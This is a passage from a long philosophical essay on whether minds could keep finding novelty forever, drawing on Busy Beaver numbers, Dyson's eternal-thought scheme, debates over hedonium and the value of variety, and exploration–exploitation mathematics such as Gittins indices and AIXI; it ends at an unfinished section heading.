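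When he wrote, the fifth number was only a conjecture. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it is 47,176,870, and Blanchard and colleagues set out the proof. They quote Tibor Radó, who invented the problem and wrote in 1963 that finding even the fourth number seemed "entirely hopeless at present". They also quote Allen Brady, who did find the fourth and predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. People evidently find it hard to tell which problems are out of reach.

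Nobody knows the sixth number, but it is enormous. The lower bound that Yudkowsky gives has 2,880 digits. By 2022 the bound had become so large, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), that nobody could write it out even by carving a digit into every atom in the cosmos. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor called mxdys broke the record twice in nine days. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the resulting bound as roughly

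$$S(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow 8.1)).$$

Here $10\uparrow\uparrow 3$ means a tower of three tens, $10^{10^{10}}$. The innermost bracket is thus a tower of about eight tens. The number it produces is the height of the next tower, and the number that tower produces is the height of the last one. To find $S(6)$ exactly, mathematicians would have to settle the fate of a machine called Antihydra, which depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always get down to 1. Nobody has proved it.)

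The proof for five states also shows how rare new behaviour can be. It covers 181,385,789 machines, and general procedures dealt with nearly all of them, leaving only 13, or about one in 14 million. Some of these 13 behaved in surprising ways, including one that runs chaotically for more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps before it settles into a loop. But anyone who already had the procedures would have learned nothing new from most of the machines. There can be infinitely many exceptions even if they are extremely rare.

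Some of the answers may also be impossible to learn. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that those axioms can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. A mind that reasoned from them alone could therefore never establish the value of $S(748)$. It could adopt stronger axioms, but it would need some reason to trust them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that the standard axioms can't settle even the value of $S(20)$. If he is right, a mind might quite early reach the limit of what it could prove, with infinitely many truths left that it couldn't.

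### Theorems and table legs

One reader of *Complex Novelty* can't see how solving the *n*th arbitrary mathematical problem is any better than making the *n*th table leg. Commenters also ask what use the 254th Busy Beaver number would be, and compare an eternity of proving useless theorems to the punishment of Sisyphus.

The complaint about usefulness is weak, because hardly anything is useful in a solved world, including music. People can also care about Busy Beaver numbers for their own sake. Blanchard and colleagues report that hundreds of people joined the discussions that led to the fifth number, and that most contributors had no academic post. *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025), a post on a computational complexity blog, says the function is obviously interesting because it outgrows every computable one. But it says that whether the actual values are worth pursuing is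 less obvious, and that the blog's writers disagree about it.

The complaint about arbitrariness is harder to answer. Most people don't know the product of 845 and 109 or last night's lottery numbers, but learning either would add little to their lives. A theorem is better than a table leg if proving it takes an idea that also works elsewhere. Some Busy Beaver problems meet this standard. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a machine with only 25 states halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Proving the value of $S(25)$ would therefore settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742. But Turing's result doesn't guarantee that there are infinitely many problems as rich as Goldbach's, and most of the unsettled machines could be as arbitrary as lottery draws.

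Deep insights are harder to keep supplying than shallow ones. Suppose an insight is deep if it makes at least a hundredth of a mind's problems easy for the first time. A mind with a fixed range of problems can then have at most a hundred deep insights, because after that no hard problems are left. In general, if the required share is $d$, there can be at most $1/d$ deep insights. The mind can have more only if its range of problems keeps growing. Yudkowsky's hope therefore depends on minds that grow, and endless mathematics alone is not enough.

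In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky asks whether abstract problems could hold anyone's interest for a million years, and answers that the mind would need to be emotionally involved in them. He proposes attaching human drives to new problems, with tension and pleasure at each stage of the work, and using the social emotions in ever more complex games for many players. He grants that a passion for the Rubik's Cube in place of food would be arbitrary, but says our taste for fat is just as arbitrary, and repetitive as well. This brings him closer to Egan's Peer than he might like, since Peer's passions also come from editing. He would say the important question is whether there is more to learn from the object of the passion. Variety alone isn't enough for him, because he expects a mind to exhaust even the vast number of possible combinations of tastes, smells and textures.

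Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to make the notion of Fun Space more precise by defining a function that takes a mind and a piece of information and returns "true" if processing the information is fun for that mind. The mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and either the information must be new to it or it must enjoy the processing. A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has what they call novelty fun. Euler may have had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, two thousand years after Euclid's. Washing the dishes usually provides neither kind of fun.

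They expect enhanced minds to have plenty of fun left, because they could reach knowledge that we can't. But they say they cannot prove that the function returns "true" infinitely often. Their formal definition makes endless fun too easy to achieve, since it counts any new information that a mind can absorb, including the grain of the next table leg. Elsewhere in the paper they say that many novelties are boring, which is surely right. The function also returns only yes or no, so it can't show whether the fun gets better or worse over time.

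### The xylophone and the kaleidoscope

Bostrom gives a reason to think that a mind's greatest discoveries come early. In a passage of *Deep Utopia* that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he tells the students at an imaginary lecture that he probably won't interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby who hits a bar and hears a note learns something about how actions cause effects, and few things she learns as an adult will change her picture of the world so much. Bostrom hopes his students find some compensation in being much more sophisticated now, even though they advance more slowly in percentage terms.

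How long learning can stay interesting depends on whether interest comes from the amount learned or from the percentage by which knowledge grows. Suppose a child who knows 100 things learns 10 more, and an adult who knows 100,000 learns 1,000 more. The adult has learned a hundred times as much, but her knowledge has grown by 1 per cent and the child's by 10. If interest depends on the amount, steady learning can keep a life equally interesting for as long as there is more to learn. If it depends on the percentage, steady learning becomes less and less interesting, and only exponential growth in knowledge could prevent this. No mind could sustain exponential growth for long. A mind that began with $10^{15}$ bits of knowledge and added 1 per cent a year would have about $10^{58}$ bits after ten thousand years, which is more than ten times the number of atoms in the Sun.

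Bostrom suggests, though, that people who miss the wonder of childhood may miss being looked after and protected from harsh realities, rather than novelty. As children, they had no bills to pay and no ageing parents to worry about. A solved world could give them most of this back. Yudkowsky expects some people to say that they are already running out of insights as deep as those of their childhood. He is confident that he has found more of these insights since his own childhood than they believe exist. He is boasting, but he may be right that they gave up looking too soon.

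Bostrom uses the image of a living kaleidoscope to answer how boring life would be if growth stopped altogether. He expects sameness at one level and "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels", rather than tedious monotony.

A kaleidoscope has a finite number of patterns. If it has twenty beads, each of which can be in a hundred distinguishable positions, there are $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, patterns, and seeing them all at one per second would take about $3\times10^{32}$ years. A viewer who works out its rules in a few minutes has nothing deep left to learn from it, but she will practically never run out of new patterns. A life could also keep providing new experiences without new deep lessons, and still not be trivial. Old friends may keep surprising each other in conversation, though neither has learned anything fundamental about human nature for years.

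### When a finite mind must repeat itself

Egan's Peer relied on the City's growth because a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually fall into a loop. A memory of $N$ bits has $2^N$ states, so a deterministic mind with no input from outside and no growth in its memory must start to repeat itself within $2^N$ steps.

A memory of 300 bits, enough for a short sentence, has $2^{300}$ or about $2\times10^{90}$ states, while the observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. At a billion steps a second, a mind with this memory could go for up to $6\times10^{73}$ years without repeating a state. It could start to loop much sooner. If someone chose at random which state follows which, the first repetition would typically come after about $2^{150}$ steps, or some $5\times10^{28}$ years.

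A human brain stores far more than 300 bits, so this limit would not affect any actual mind for an unimaginably long time. It matters, though, to a mind that expects to live for ever. If such a mind is closed, finite and deterministic, it will spend all but a finite part of its life in a loop, however much it loves novelty. It would not find the repetition tedious, because its memories are part of its state. Each time it returns to an earlier state, it has exactly the memories it had then, so it does not remember having been there before.

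Randomness or news from outside could break the loop, but only a memory that kept growing could give the mind new states for ever.

### Whether thought could go on for ever

The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, argued that thought and memory could continue without end in a universe that expands forever. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, that protons never decay, and that a mind can copy itself into a colder form. The colder mind would think more slowly, in proportion to its temperature $T$, but its power consumption would fall faster, in proportion to $T^2$. Each moment of thought would therefore use energy in proportion to $T$, so a mind that kept cooling could get more and more thought from each unit of energy.

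The difficulty is waste heat. The most that a body can radiate falls in proportion to $T^3$, so below a certain temperature a mind would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind sleeps for longer and longer periods while its radiator goes on working. In his example, both the temperature and the fraction of time awake fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The total amount of thought and the total energy are then proportional to

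$$\int t^{-3/4}\,dt \quad\text{and}\quad \int t^{-9/8}\,dt.$$

The amount of thought grows without limit, as $t^{1/4}$ where $t$ is time, while the total energy used stays finite. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worth having with a finite memory, because one would eventually have to erase every trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory made of a fixed number of atoms can't grow for ever, so he proposed using analog quantities instead, such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. Suppose each angle gained one bit whenever the age of the universe doubled. In Dyson's example, the mind's experienced lifetime doubles only when the universe becomes sixteen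 times older, so each such doubling would add four bits per angle. The mind would never stop acquiring permanent knowledge, but it would acquire it more and more slowly.

*Scientific Eschatology* notes that a store of information can grow for ever only if the system's entropy has no upper limit. Dyson's universe meets this condition because the volume over which the mind can spread its energy keeps increasing.

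About twenty years later, astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that this would ruin Dyson's plan. If the acceleration continues, no new information can ever reach us from beyond a horizon about 18 billion light years away. In a little over two trillion years, everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters will have faded from view. Space will also be full of faint radiation at a constant temperature, and a mind could make itself colder than this only by spending energy on refrigeration. In Dyson's theory, a moment of thought costs energy $kQT$, where $Q$ measures the mind's complexity and $k$ is a physical constant. If $T$ can never fall below some minimum, the number of moments that a mind can get from a supply of energy $E$ is at most

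$$\frac{E}{kQT_{\min}},$$

which is finite.

Krauss and Starkman also think that Dyson's plan would fail even if the expansion of the universe weren't accelerating. They argue that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy and information in any expanding universe, and that the alarm clocks needed to end each hibernation would eventually break. Dyson didn't concede. In NASA's *Life in the Universe*, the summary of a talk he gave, he traces the disagreement to different ideas of what life is. He takes life to be analog, while they take it to be digital, and he thinks digital life would find it much harder to survive. If life is analog, his plan may work in a universe whose expansion doesn't accelerate. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) says the plan does not work if the acceleration continues, and cites Dyson himself for this.

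Physics also bears on whether a mind would settle into one final state or keep seeking new experience. In principle, a computer can run on as little energy as one likes if it works slowly enough and never erases anything. But a mind whose memory is full can't learn anything new without erasing something old, and erasing takes energy. Krauss and Starkman accept that "an existence, even nirvana" might be possible without any erasing, though they would not call it life, because it would only reshuffle the same data. If they are right about the energy that erasing requires, a mind that settled into a loop could make the same supply last longer than one that went on learning.

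### Which would run out first

Krauss and Starkman put the time available to a civilisation at more than $10^{50}$ to $10^{100}$ years. A mind that took a billion steps a second for $10^{100}$ years would take about $3\times10^{116}$ steps. A 400-bit memory has about $2.6\times10^{120}$ possible states, thousands of times the number of steps. Any mind of reasonable size would therefore run out of time long before it ran out of new states, so a mind that only wanted to avoid repeating itself exactly would not be forced to settle into one final state.

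Deep novelty could run out much sooner. A mind that stopped growing could have only a limited number of insights that transformed its understanding, and if Bostrom is right about the xylophone, it would have the biggest ones early. A mind could find more by growing, but only while it had the matter and energy to grow. The faster Fun Space grows with intelligence, the longer the great discoveries would last, but nobody has shown how fast it grows. The mind might still be making great discoveries when its energy ran out, or nearly all of those $10^{100}$ years might come after the last one.

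A society might run out of discoveries sooner than a solitary mind. A reader of *Complex Novelty* expects that people will one day copy insights directly between brains. Only an insight that was new to everyone would then count as a discovery, and working out a known one without copying it would feel like pretending. A billion minds that shared everything would each make, on average, a billionth of the discoveries. They could make the discoveries last longer by keeping some answers to themselves, as people do with the endings of detective stories. Once the discoveries ran out, a mind that cared only about great ones would have to find something else to want, while a mind that also enjoyed minor variations, such as the patterns in a kaleidoscope, could carry on as before.

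## Whether repeating the best experience is as good as variety

A mind with plenty of new experiences left might still do better to repeat an old one. Suppose it has found the best experience it can have, and has edited itself so that the thousandth repetition feels as good as the first. Whether it should keep repeating that experience depends on how much each repetition adds to the total value.

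### Two ways of adding up

Suppose the mind has 100 units of energy to divide between two experiences. Each unit buys one instance of experience A, worth 4, or one of experience B, worth 3. If every repetition counts in full, spending $x$ units on A and $y$ units on B gives a total of

$$4x+3y.$$

Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources, and each unit yields a value of 4 if spent on experience A or 3 if spent on experience B. Spending everything on A gives 400, and an even split gives 350. Moving a unit from B to A always adds 1, so the mind should spend nothing on B. The same would be true if B were worth 3.99 per unit.

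Now suppose that repetitions of the same experience add less and less, so that the total is

$$4\sqrt{x}+3\sqrt{y}.$$

Spending everything on A now gives 40. Moving a single unit from A to B would lose about 0.2 and gain 3. The mind should keep moving energy until a little more would add the same amount to either experience, which means that

$$\frac{4}{2\sqrt{x}}=\frac{3}{2\sqrt{y}}.$$

This happens when $x$ is 64 and $y$ is 36, which gives a total of 32 + 18 = 50. The gain is larger with more experiences to choose from. A hundred different experiences as good as A, with one unit spent on each, would be worth 400, ten times as much as a hundred repetitions of A.

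The second formula takes a separate square root for each experience. If it took the square root of the whole sum, $\sqrt{4x+3y}$, the mind should again choose only A, because a larger sum always has a larger square root. Diminishing returns therefore favour variety only if they apply to each kind of experience separately. Boredom can't cause the diminishing returns here, because the hundredth A feels as good as the first, so a defender of variety has to give another reason why it would add less value.

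### The case for hedonium

Hedonium is matter organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource, and people usually imagine it as one experience repeated. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why linear views lead to something like it. If each parcel of matter and energy adds to total value independently of what the other parcels contain, some arrangement of a parcel must give the most value per unit of resource. The best future then consists of as many copies of that arrangement as possible.

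This conclusion can also be reached without linear addition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares a vast population living very good and very different lives, which he calls Variety, with an equally large population of exact copies of its best-off person, which he calls Homogeneity. If everyone in Variety were raised to the well-being of the best-off person while their lives stayed as different as before, nobody would lose and nearly everyone would gain, so the world would be better. It would then have the same number of people at each level of well-being as Homogeneity. If only those levels matter, the improved world and Homogeneity are equally good, so Homogeneity must be better than the original Variety. The argument also works for someone who cares about average well-being or equality. A person who values variety has to deny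 that only the levels matter.

Both arguments leave open how large the repeated thing is. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it could be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a planet with an epoch of history. A reader commenting on MacAskill's responses to critics of *The Saturation View* adds that if well-being depends on relationships between people who differ, one would have to copy whole communities. The reader found repeatedly copying an improved Earth much less disturbing than copying one happy person. The case for hedonium in its usual form therefore also requires the claim that simple bliss gives more value per unit of energy than a long and varied life. A hedonist has some reason to believe this, since a varied life uses energy on many things besides pleasure.

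The gap between the best experience and the rest also matters, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could be huge. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he really would have. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. If A were worth 400 instead of 4, B would get less than a hundredth of a unit of energy even under the square-root formula.

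### Films and lives

Most people wouldn't pay anywhere near a hundred times as much to watch a film a hundred times as to watch it once. The same is true of saving a hundred strangers rather than one. The computer engineer Wei Dai compared the two cases in his 2009 essay *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity*. People think it wise to value the hundredth viewing less, because of boredom, but many of them think it a mistake to value the hundredth life less. Psychologists call this second tendency scope insensitivity. Dai was responding to Yudkowsky, who wanted to protect boredom but treated scope insensitivity as a failure to multiply. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later listed the essay among early posts about places where Yudkowsky "wasn't careful enough".

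Dai doubts that scope insensitivity is bad arithmetic, because people can multiply by eight in other settings and their responses start to flatten with the second life saved. He thinks it is more likely an adaptation, like boredom. The good feeling we get from saving a stranger can't justify treating lives differently from films, because watching a good film feels good too. Dai says that any argument for counting lives in full should not apply equally well to films.

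One argument that passes this test is that repetition should be discounted only when it reduces the benefit. Someone watching a film for the hundredth time gets less from it than she did at first, so it is right to value that viewing less. But the hundredth stranger a person rescues gets as much from being alive as the first did, so that rescue should count just as much, even though the rescuer's feelings have faded.

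This helps the hedonist, since a mind that has edited out boredom enjoys the hundredth repetition as much as the first. But the hundred strangers already exist, and each would lose something if nobody rescued them. If the mind uses its energy for a different experience instead of a repetition, nobody is left without help. So someone can give every rescued life full value and still think that the world gains less from each new copy of an experience.

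Dai expects that people who reflected carefully would keep some of their boredom, and would become more empathetic without valuing lives in strict proportion to their number. He also warns against removing boredom piecemeal, because a person who removed only some of it might end up endlessly repeating the one thing that no longer bored her, without ever having judged repetition best.

### Whether two copies make two experiences

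Linear counting assumes that repeating an experience produces another one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He defends the view that there are two, which he calls Duplication, over the view that there is only one, which he calls Unification.

One of Bostrom's reasons for rejecting Unification is that if copying a brain in agony didn't increase the amount of agony, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy. Another is that if the universe is so large that every possible experience occurs somewhere, then under Unification nothing we did could add an experience or prevent one, which he finds unacceptable.

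*Re: Bostrom Paper*, a mailing-list reply from 2008, calls Bostrom's appeal to practical consequences "wishful thinking" and argues that ethics still applies because some histories are rarer than others. The objection has some force, since a conclusion can be both terrible and true. But Bostrom suggests that the practical consequences may be part of what we mean by saying that there are two experiences, which would make them relevant evidence. The reply also concedes much of what he wanted, because if it matters how common an experience is, then making another copy can matter.

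*Quantity of experience* also argues that a system with unreliable components, or one that runs partly in parallel, can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. If so, anyone building hedonium would have to know how much experience a machine contained, as well as how pleasant it was.

Bostrom's question is about brains that exist side by side, but it also applies to a single mind in a loop. If the mind returns to exactly the same state, memories included, a believer in Unification might say that the second round adds nothing, so an eternity in the loop would be worth no more than one round. On Duplication, each round would count again. The problem would not arise for a mind that remembered the earlier rounds, because its states would differ.

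Unification supports variety less than it seems to. MacAskill points out that, when unification is combined with ordinary addition, an exact copy adds no value, but a copy in which a background object is a slightly different shade adds full value. The best future would then contain an enormous number of lives that differ only trivially. Yudkowsky didn't count recoloured pixels as novelty, so this future would be unlikely to satisfy him.

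### Yudkowsky's warning and the hedonist's reply

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom. It spends the rest of time, and everything within its reach, "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". The experience may be wonderful, and Yudkowsky would be glad for it to happen once. He uses the case to argue that value has several dimensions, and that losing one can leave a future with almost nothing of worth.

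A hedonist can answer that "over and over" describes how this future would look to a spectator. Nobody living in it would find it monotonous, and each moment would be as good for whoever has it as if it were unique. *Value is Fragile* assumes that losing variety means losing value, which the hedonist denies.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the related objection to MacAskill that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people worse off and "no one benefits from this variety". *The Reified Referent*, an essay that quotes the exchange, adds that the value of novelty may be counted twice. If a familiar experience and a novel one feel equally good, the measure of how good they feel already includes whatever the novelty contributes.

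MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that a ban on such claims would also rule out any value in nature or art beyond what people get from it. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts that nature and art have such value, but it won't persuade a hedonist, who rejects it. MacAskill therefore appeals to choices within one life. He thinks many people offered an extremely long life would prefer a range of wonderful experiences to their single best moment repeated, even if they could never get bored. During a slightly less wonderful moment, a person living the varied life could complain that she might have had the best one, but she would be ignoring the value of her life as a whole. MacAskill says we should judge a universe the same way if utilitarians are right that the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental.

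The main question is whether a moment's value depends on the moments around it. A hedonist who says it never does will choose the repeated moment within one life too, and MacAskill has no further argument against this choice. His appeal works better on people who share his preference for variety, but even they may find it hard to set aside their ordinary dread of boredom when choosing, just as many people failed to accept the stipulations of the experience machine thought experiment.

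He also compares experiences with achievements and works of art. The first person to reach the South Pole did something more valuable than the thousandth, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica. Both judgements are common, but the first person to reach the Pole had to overcome dangers that nobody yet understood, and we may admire the *David* because Michelangelo made it. Neither explanation applies to a pleasant experience that a machine can produce on demand.

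MacAskill considers whether people like variety only because they don't know what is valuable and want to hedge. Hedging can't fully explain why a linear maximiser would choose variety, because if she is unsure whether A or B is better, she should still put all her resources into the one with the higher expected value. She would divide them only if she disliked risk or expected to learn something from trying both.

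### How fast repetitions could lose their value

*The Saturation View* turns the preference for variety into a formula. In its toy version, nine kinds of experience occupy a three-by-three grid, with similar kinds next to each other. An experience spreads its well-being evenly over its own cell and the neighbouring ones. A cell that receives a total of $x$ is worth

$$\frac{x}{x+1},$$

which never quite reaches 1. Suppose an experience with a well-being of 6 sits in the middle of one side. It reaches six cells and gives each of them 1, so it is worth 6 × ½ = 3. A second copy raises the total to 4 and a third to 4.5. No number of copies could take it past 6, while a world with enough of every kind could come close to 9. Changing the colour of an object in the background makes little difference, because the new experience lights up almost the same region as the old one.

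MacAskill prefers a much gentler curve for the real theory. He suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the limit, and that before then repetitions would count almost in full. At one repetition a second, a single mind would need about $3\times10^{28}$ years to reach $10^{36}$ repetitions. A civilisation running a trillion trillion copies at once would need only about 32,000 years. On this version, variety could matter greatly to a civilisation but hardly at all to a single mind.

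That fits badly with his argument from choices within one life. A life of a billion years contains only about $3\times10^{16}$ seconds, so under the gentle curve each repeat of the best second would keep almost its full value, and repeating it would be better than variety. Yet he expects people to turn down that life. He could use a steeper curve within lives than across them, and he mentions a two-stage version of the view. But he would then need to explain why the curves differ, since he has argued that the boundaries between people don't matter much.

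A stronger objection concerns suffering. If repeating a familiar pleasure adds little value, repeating a familiar agony should likewise do little harm. MacAskill admits that his symmetrical version of the view could justify adding an enormous amount of suffering to a world already full of similar suffering, for the sake of one barely good life. He regards the difficulty of handling very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view. He could count all suffering in full and let only the value of good experiences level off, but then a tiny risk of enough additional suffering could outweigh a near-certainty of bliss. Most people would say that the millionth identical torture is as bad as the first, so a defender of variety has to explain why pleasure is different.

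### Linear and bounded value in the long-term future

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. On a linear view, this requires using almost all reachable resources in a very particular way. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so even an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

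Some people avoid this result by supposing that value has an upper limit. A limit on the total doesn't make variety valuable, but it can make variety cheap. Suppose a total well-being of $W$ has a value of

$$1-e^{-W/100},$$

which approaches 1 as $W$ grows. If we add up the 100 units linearly, as in the first example, spending everything on A gives a $W$ of 400 and a value of about 0.982. The 64–36 split gives 364 and about 0.974. The split costs 9 per cent of the well-being but less than 1 per cent of the value. A mind close to the limit could enjoy as much variety as it liked, though on this view it would gain nothing by doing so.

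The effect of a limit on value depends on what the limit covers. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, then our actions can move the total only a short way along the curve, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. The same is true of saving lives. If the value of the human population rose with the square root of its size, then with eight billion people alive, the hundredth life saved would add only about one part in 160 million less than the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that under a universe-wide limit, value is still linear in practice, so there is still pressure to find the most efficient arrangement and repeat it.

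A low limit on the difference that humanity makes would remove this pressure. But such a view becomes extremely demanding in another way if it counts good and bad things separately. Once the good things are close to their limit, more of them can't make up for the bad ones, so even a tiny proportion of suffering, spread over billions of galaxies, could cancel half the value of the future. Adding good and bad together before applying the limit avoids this, but a slight change in their balance could then turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

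Someone unsure which view is right can't choose variety just to be safe. *No Easy Eutopia* warns that a future of identical, perfectly optimised lives could lose almost all its value if diversity matters. It also warns that a future of lives full of friendship and achievement could waste most of its resources if only conscious experience counts. On the methods of comparing moral theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, more is at stake in reaching the best future on unbounded views, so those views carry more weight in the decision. They don't insist on this conclusion because other methods give different answers.

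People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Moorhouse cautions against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren. Our own world without suffering might score no higher, and its people would still have very good lives.

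## Whether curiosity would end in an ideal reasoner

A mind that didn't value variety for its own sake might still need a lot of it, because better methods help with almost any goal and a mind often finds them by trying new things. If that need never ended, no rational mind would settle into a final state, whatever it valued.

### Tyler's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Tim Tyler, who often comments on LessWrong, argues in a reply to *In Praise of Boredom* that almost any goal-directed agent will get bored. An agent searches badly if it keeps sampling the same spot, so an efficient one will tend to move on. Tyler calls this tendency boredom and considers it a "universal instrumental value" because it helps with almost any goal. It is selective, so an agent that mines gold would tire of research that never produced results but not of digging holes. He concludes that nobody has to build boredom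 into such agents by hand.

Yudkowsky anticipates the argument in the essay. He accepts that every agent must choose between exploration (trying options of unknown worth) and exploitation (using the best option already known), but he expects an efficient maximiser to do most of its exploring early. Consider a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it devotes large resources to finding better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips. As the search yields less, it shifts resources from thinking to production, always using the best method it has found. If it can work out the results by thought, it may hardly need to try things out. Yudkowsky thinks humans are different because they want mid-level novelty for its own sake.

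*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence with a billion galaxies that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, the tastier the better. It can judge a cheesecake only by eating it. It might spend a million years and one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, until any further improvement would be negligible. Then it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind and eat that until the end of time.

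Tyler replies that the paperclip machine stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search space, which is a feature of the example and not of efficient agents in general. He adds that learning to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments would be so large. He may well be right, but Yudkowsky can accept this, because ten million years of exploration would still be a brief opening phase for a mind that expected to last $10^{50}$ years.

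They also mean different things by boredom. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes curiosity as something people value for itself, curiosity as an evolved drive, and the behaviour that drive produces. Tyler's argument shows at most that an efficient agent needs the behaviour. It could behave this way by estimating the value of information, meaning how much its decisions would improve if it knew more, and investigating whenever that improvement was worth the time and resources. Some discoveries are useful in ways nobody could foresee, like treasure under a discoloured patch of ground. The agent could allow for these by tracking how often odd-looking things had turned out to matter.

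The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a practical reason for building in curiosity anyway. An agent with limited computing power and rare rewards could waste a lot of time learning from scratch that curiosity is useful. This is a good reason to make a young mind curious, but a much weaker one for a mind that has already understood most things and can calculate when a search is worthwhile.

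### One trial and then no more

In a simple example of such a calculation, a mind chooses at each step between a familiar option, which gives a reward of 0.6, and an untried one, whose reward is either always 1 or always 0. The mind assigns a probability of $p$ to the reward being always 1. It values a reward one step later at $g$ times as much, where $g$ is below 1.

If the mind never tries the new option, its future is worth $0.6/(1-g)$. If it does try, one step is enough to learn everything. Either it has found an option that pays 1 for ever, or it gets nothing for one step and goes back to 0.6. The trial is worth making when

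$$\frac{p}{1-g}+(1-p)\frac{0.6g}{1-g}>\frac{0.6}{1-g},$$

which simplifies to

$$p>\frac{0.6(1-g)}{1-0.6g}.$$

The probability has to exceed about 0.13 for $g=0.9$, but only about 0.015 for $g=0.99$. Patient minds should therefore investigate very unlikely prospects, as Tyler would expect. But after one trial the mind has nothing left to learn, and it repeats the better option for ever.

Adding more options need not keep the search going. Suppose there is an endless row of them, each with a fixed payment that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals the payment. The mind should keep trying new options until it finds one that pays at least

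$$x=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-g}}{g}.$$

With $g=0.9$ it should stop at 0.76, after about four trials on average. With $g=0.99$ it should stop at 0.91, after about eleven trials, and with $g=0.9999$ at 0.99, after about a hundred. Infinitely many better options remain in the row, but the mind should expect to lose more by looking for them than it would gain.

### Giving up on the better option

In these examples, one trial reveals everything about an option. Learning usually takes more than one trial, and researchers often study it with the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines that each have their own fixed odds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, describes the dilemma as a choice between the machine with the best average so far and the machine the player is most uncertain about.

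In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found the best strategy for a player who discounts future rewards by a constant factor and chooses among machines, where playing one gives no information about the others. The player always chooses the machine with the highest score, now known as its Gittins index. A machine's index is the fixed payment per step that would make the player indifferent between taking that payment from the start and playing the machine at least once, with the right to switch to the payment at any later step.

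The untried option in the first problem has an index of

$$\frac{p}{1-g(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0.9, the index is about 0.91, although the option's average reward is only 0.5. The extra 0.41 comes from the chance to act on what the trial reveals. After the trial the index is 1 or 0, because there is nothing more to learn.

Even the best strategy can leave a mind with the worse option for ever. Suppose a mind can choose between a familiar option that pays 0.6 each time and a new machine that it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. A good machine pays 1 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, while a bad one never pays. With a discount factor of $g=0.9$, the mind should try the machine. If the first try pays nothing, the probability that the machine is good falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and a second try would be worthwhile only above 0.18. The mind then goes back to the familiar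 option, where it learns nothing more about the machine and so never tries it again. It will lose one good machine in ten this way. With $g=0.99$, it would give up only if the first two tries failed, and would lose one good machine in a hundred. With $g=0.999$, it would allow three failures and lose one in a thousand. Greater patience makes the mistake rarer, but no constant discount factor below 1 rules it out.

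Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild described a shopkeeper who tests two prices and may settle permanently on the less profitable one, even though she experiments as well as anyone could. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable world, gives simpler worlds more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its initial beliefs, so it can fall short of the best possible behaviour even in the long run. A rational mind may therefore stop searching before it has found the best state available, because more searching no longer seems worthwhile.

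### What reopens the search

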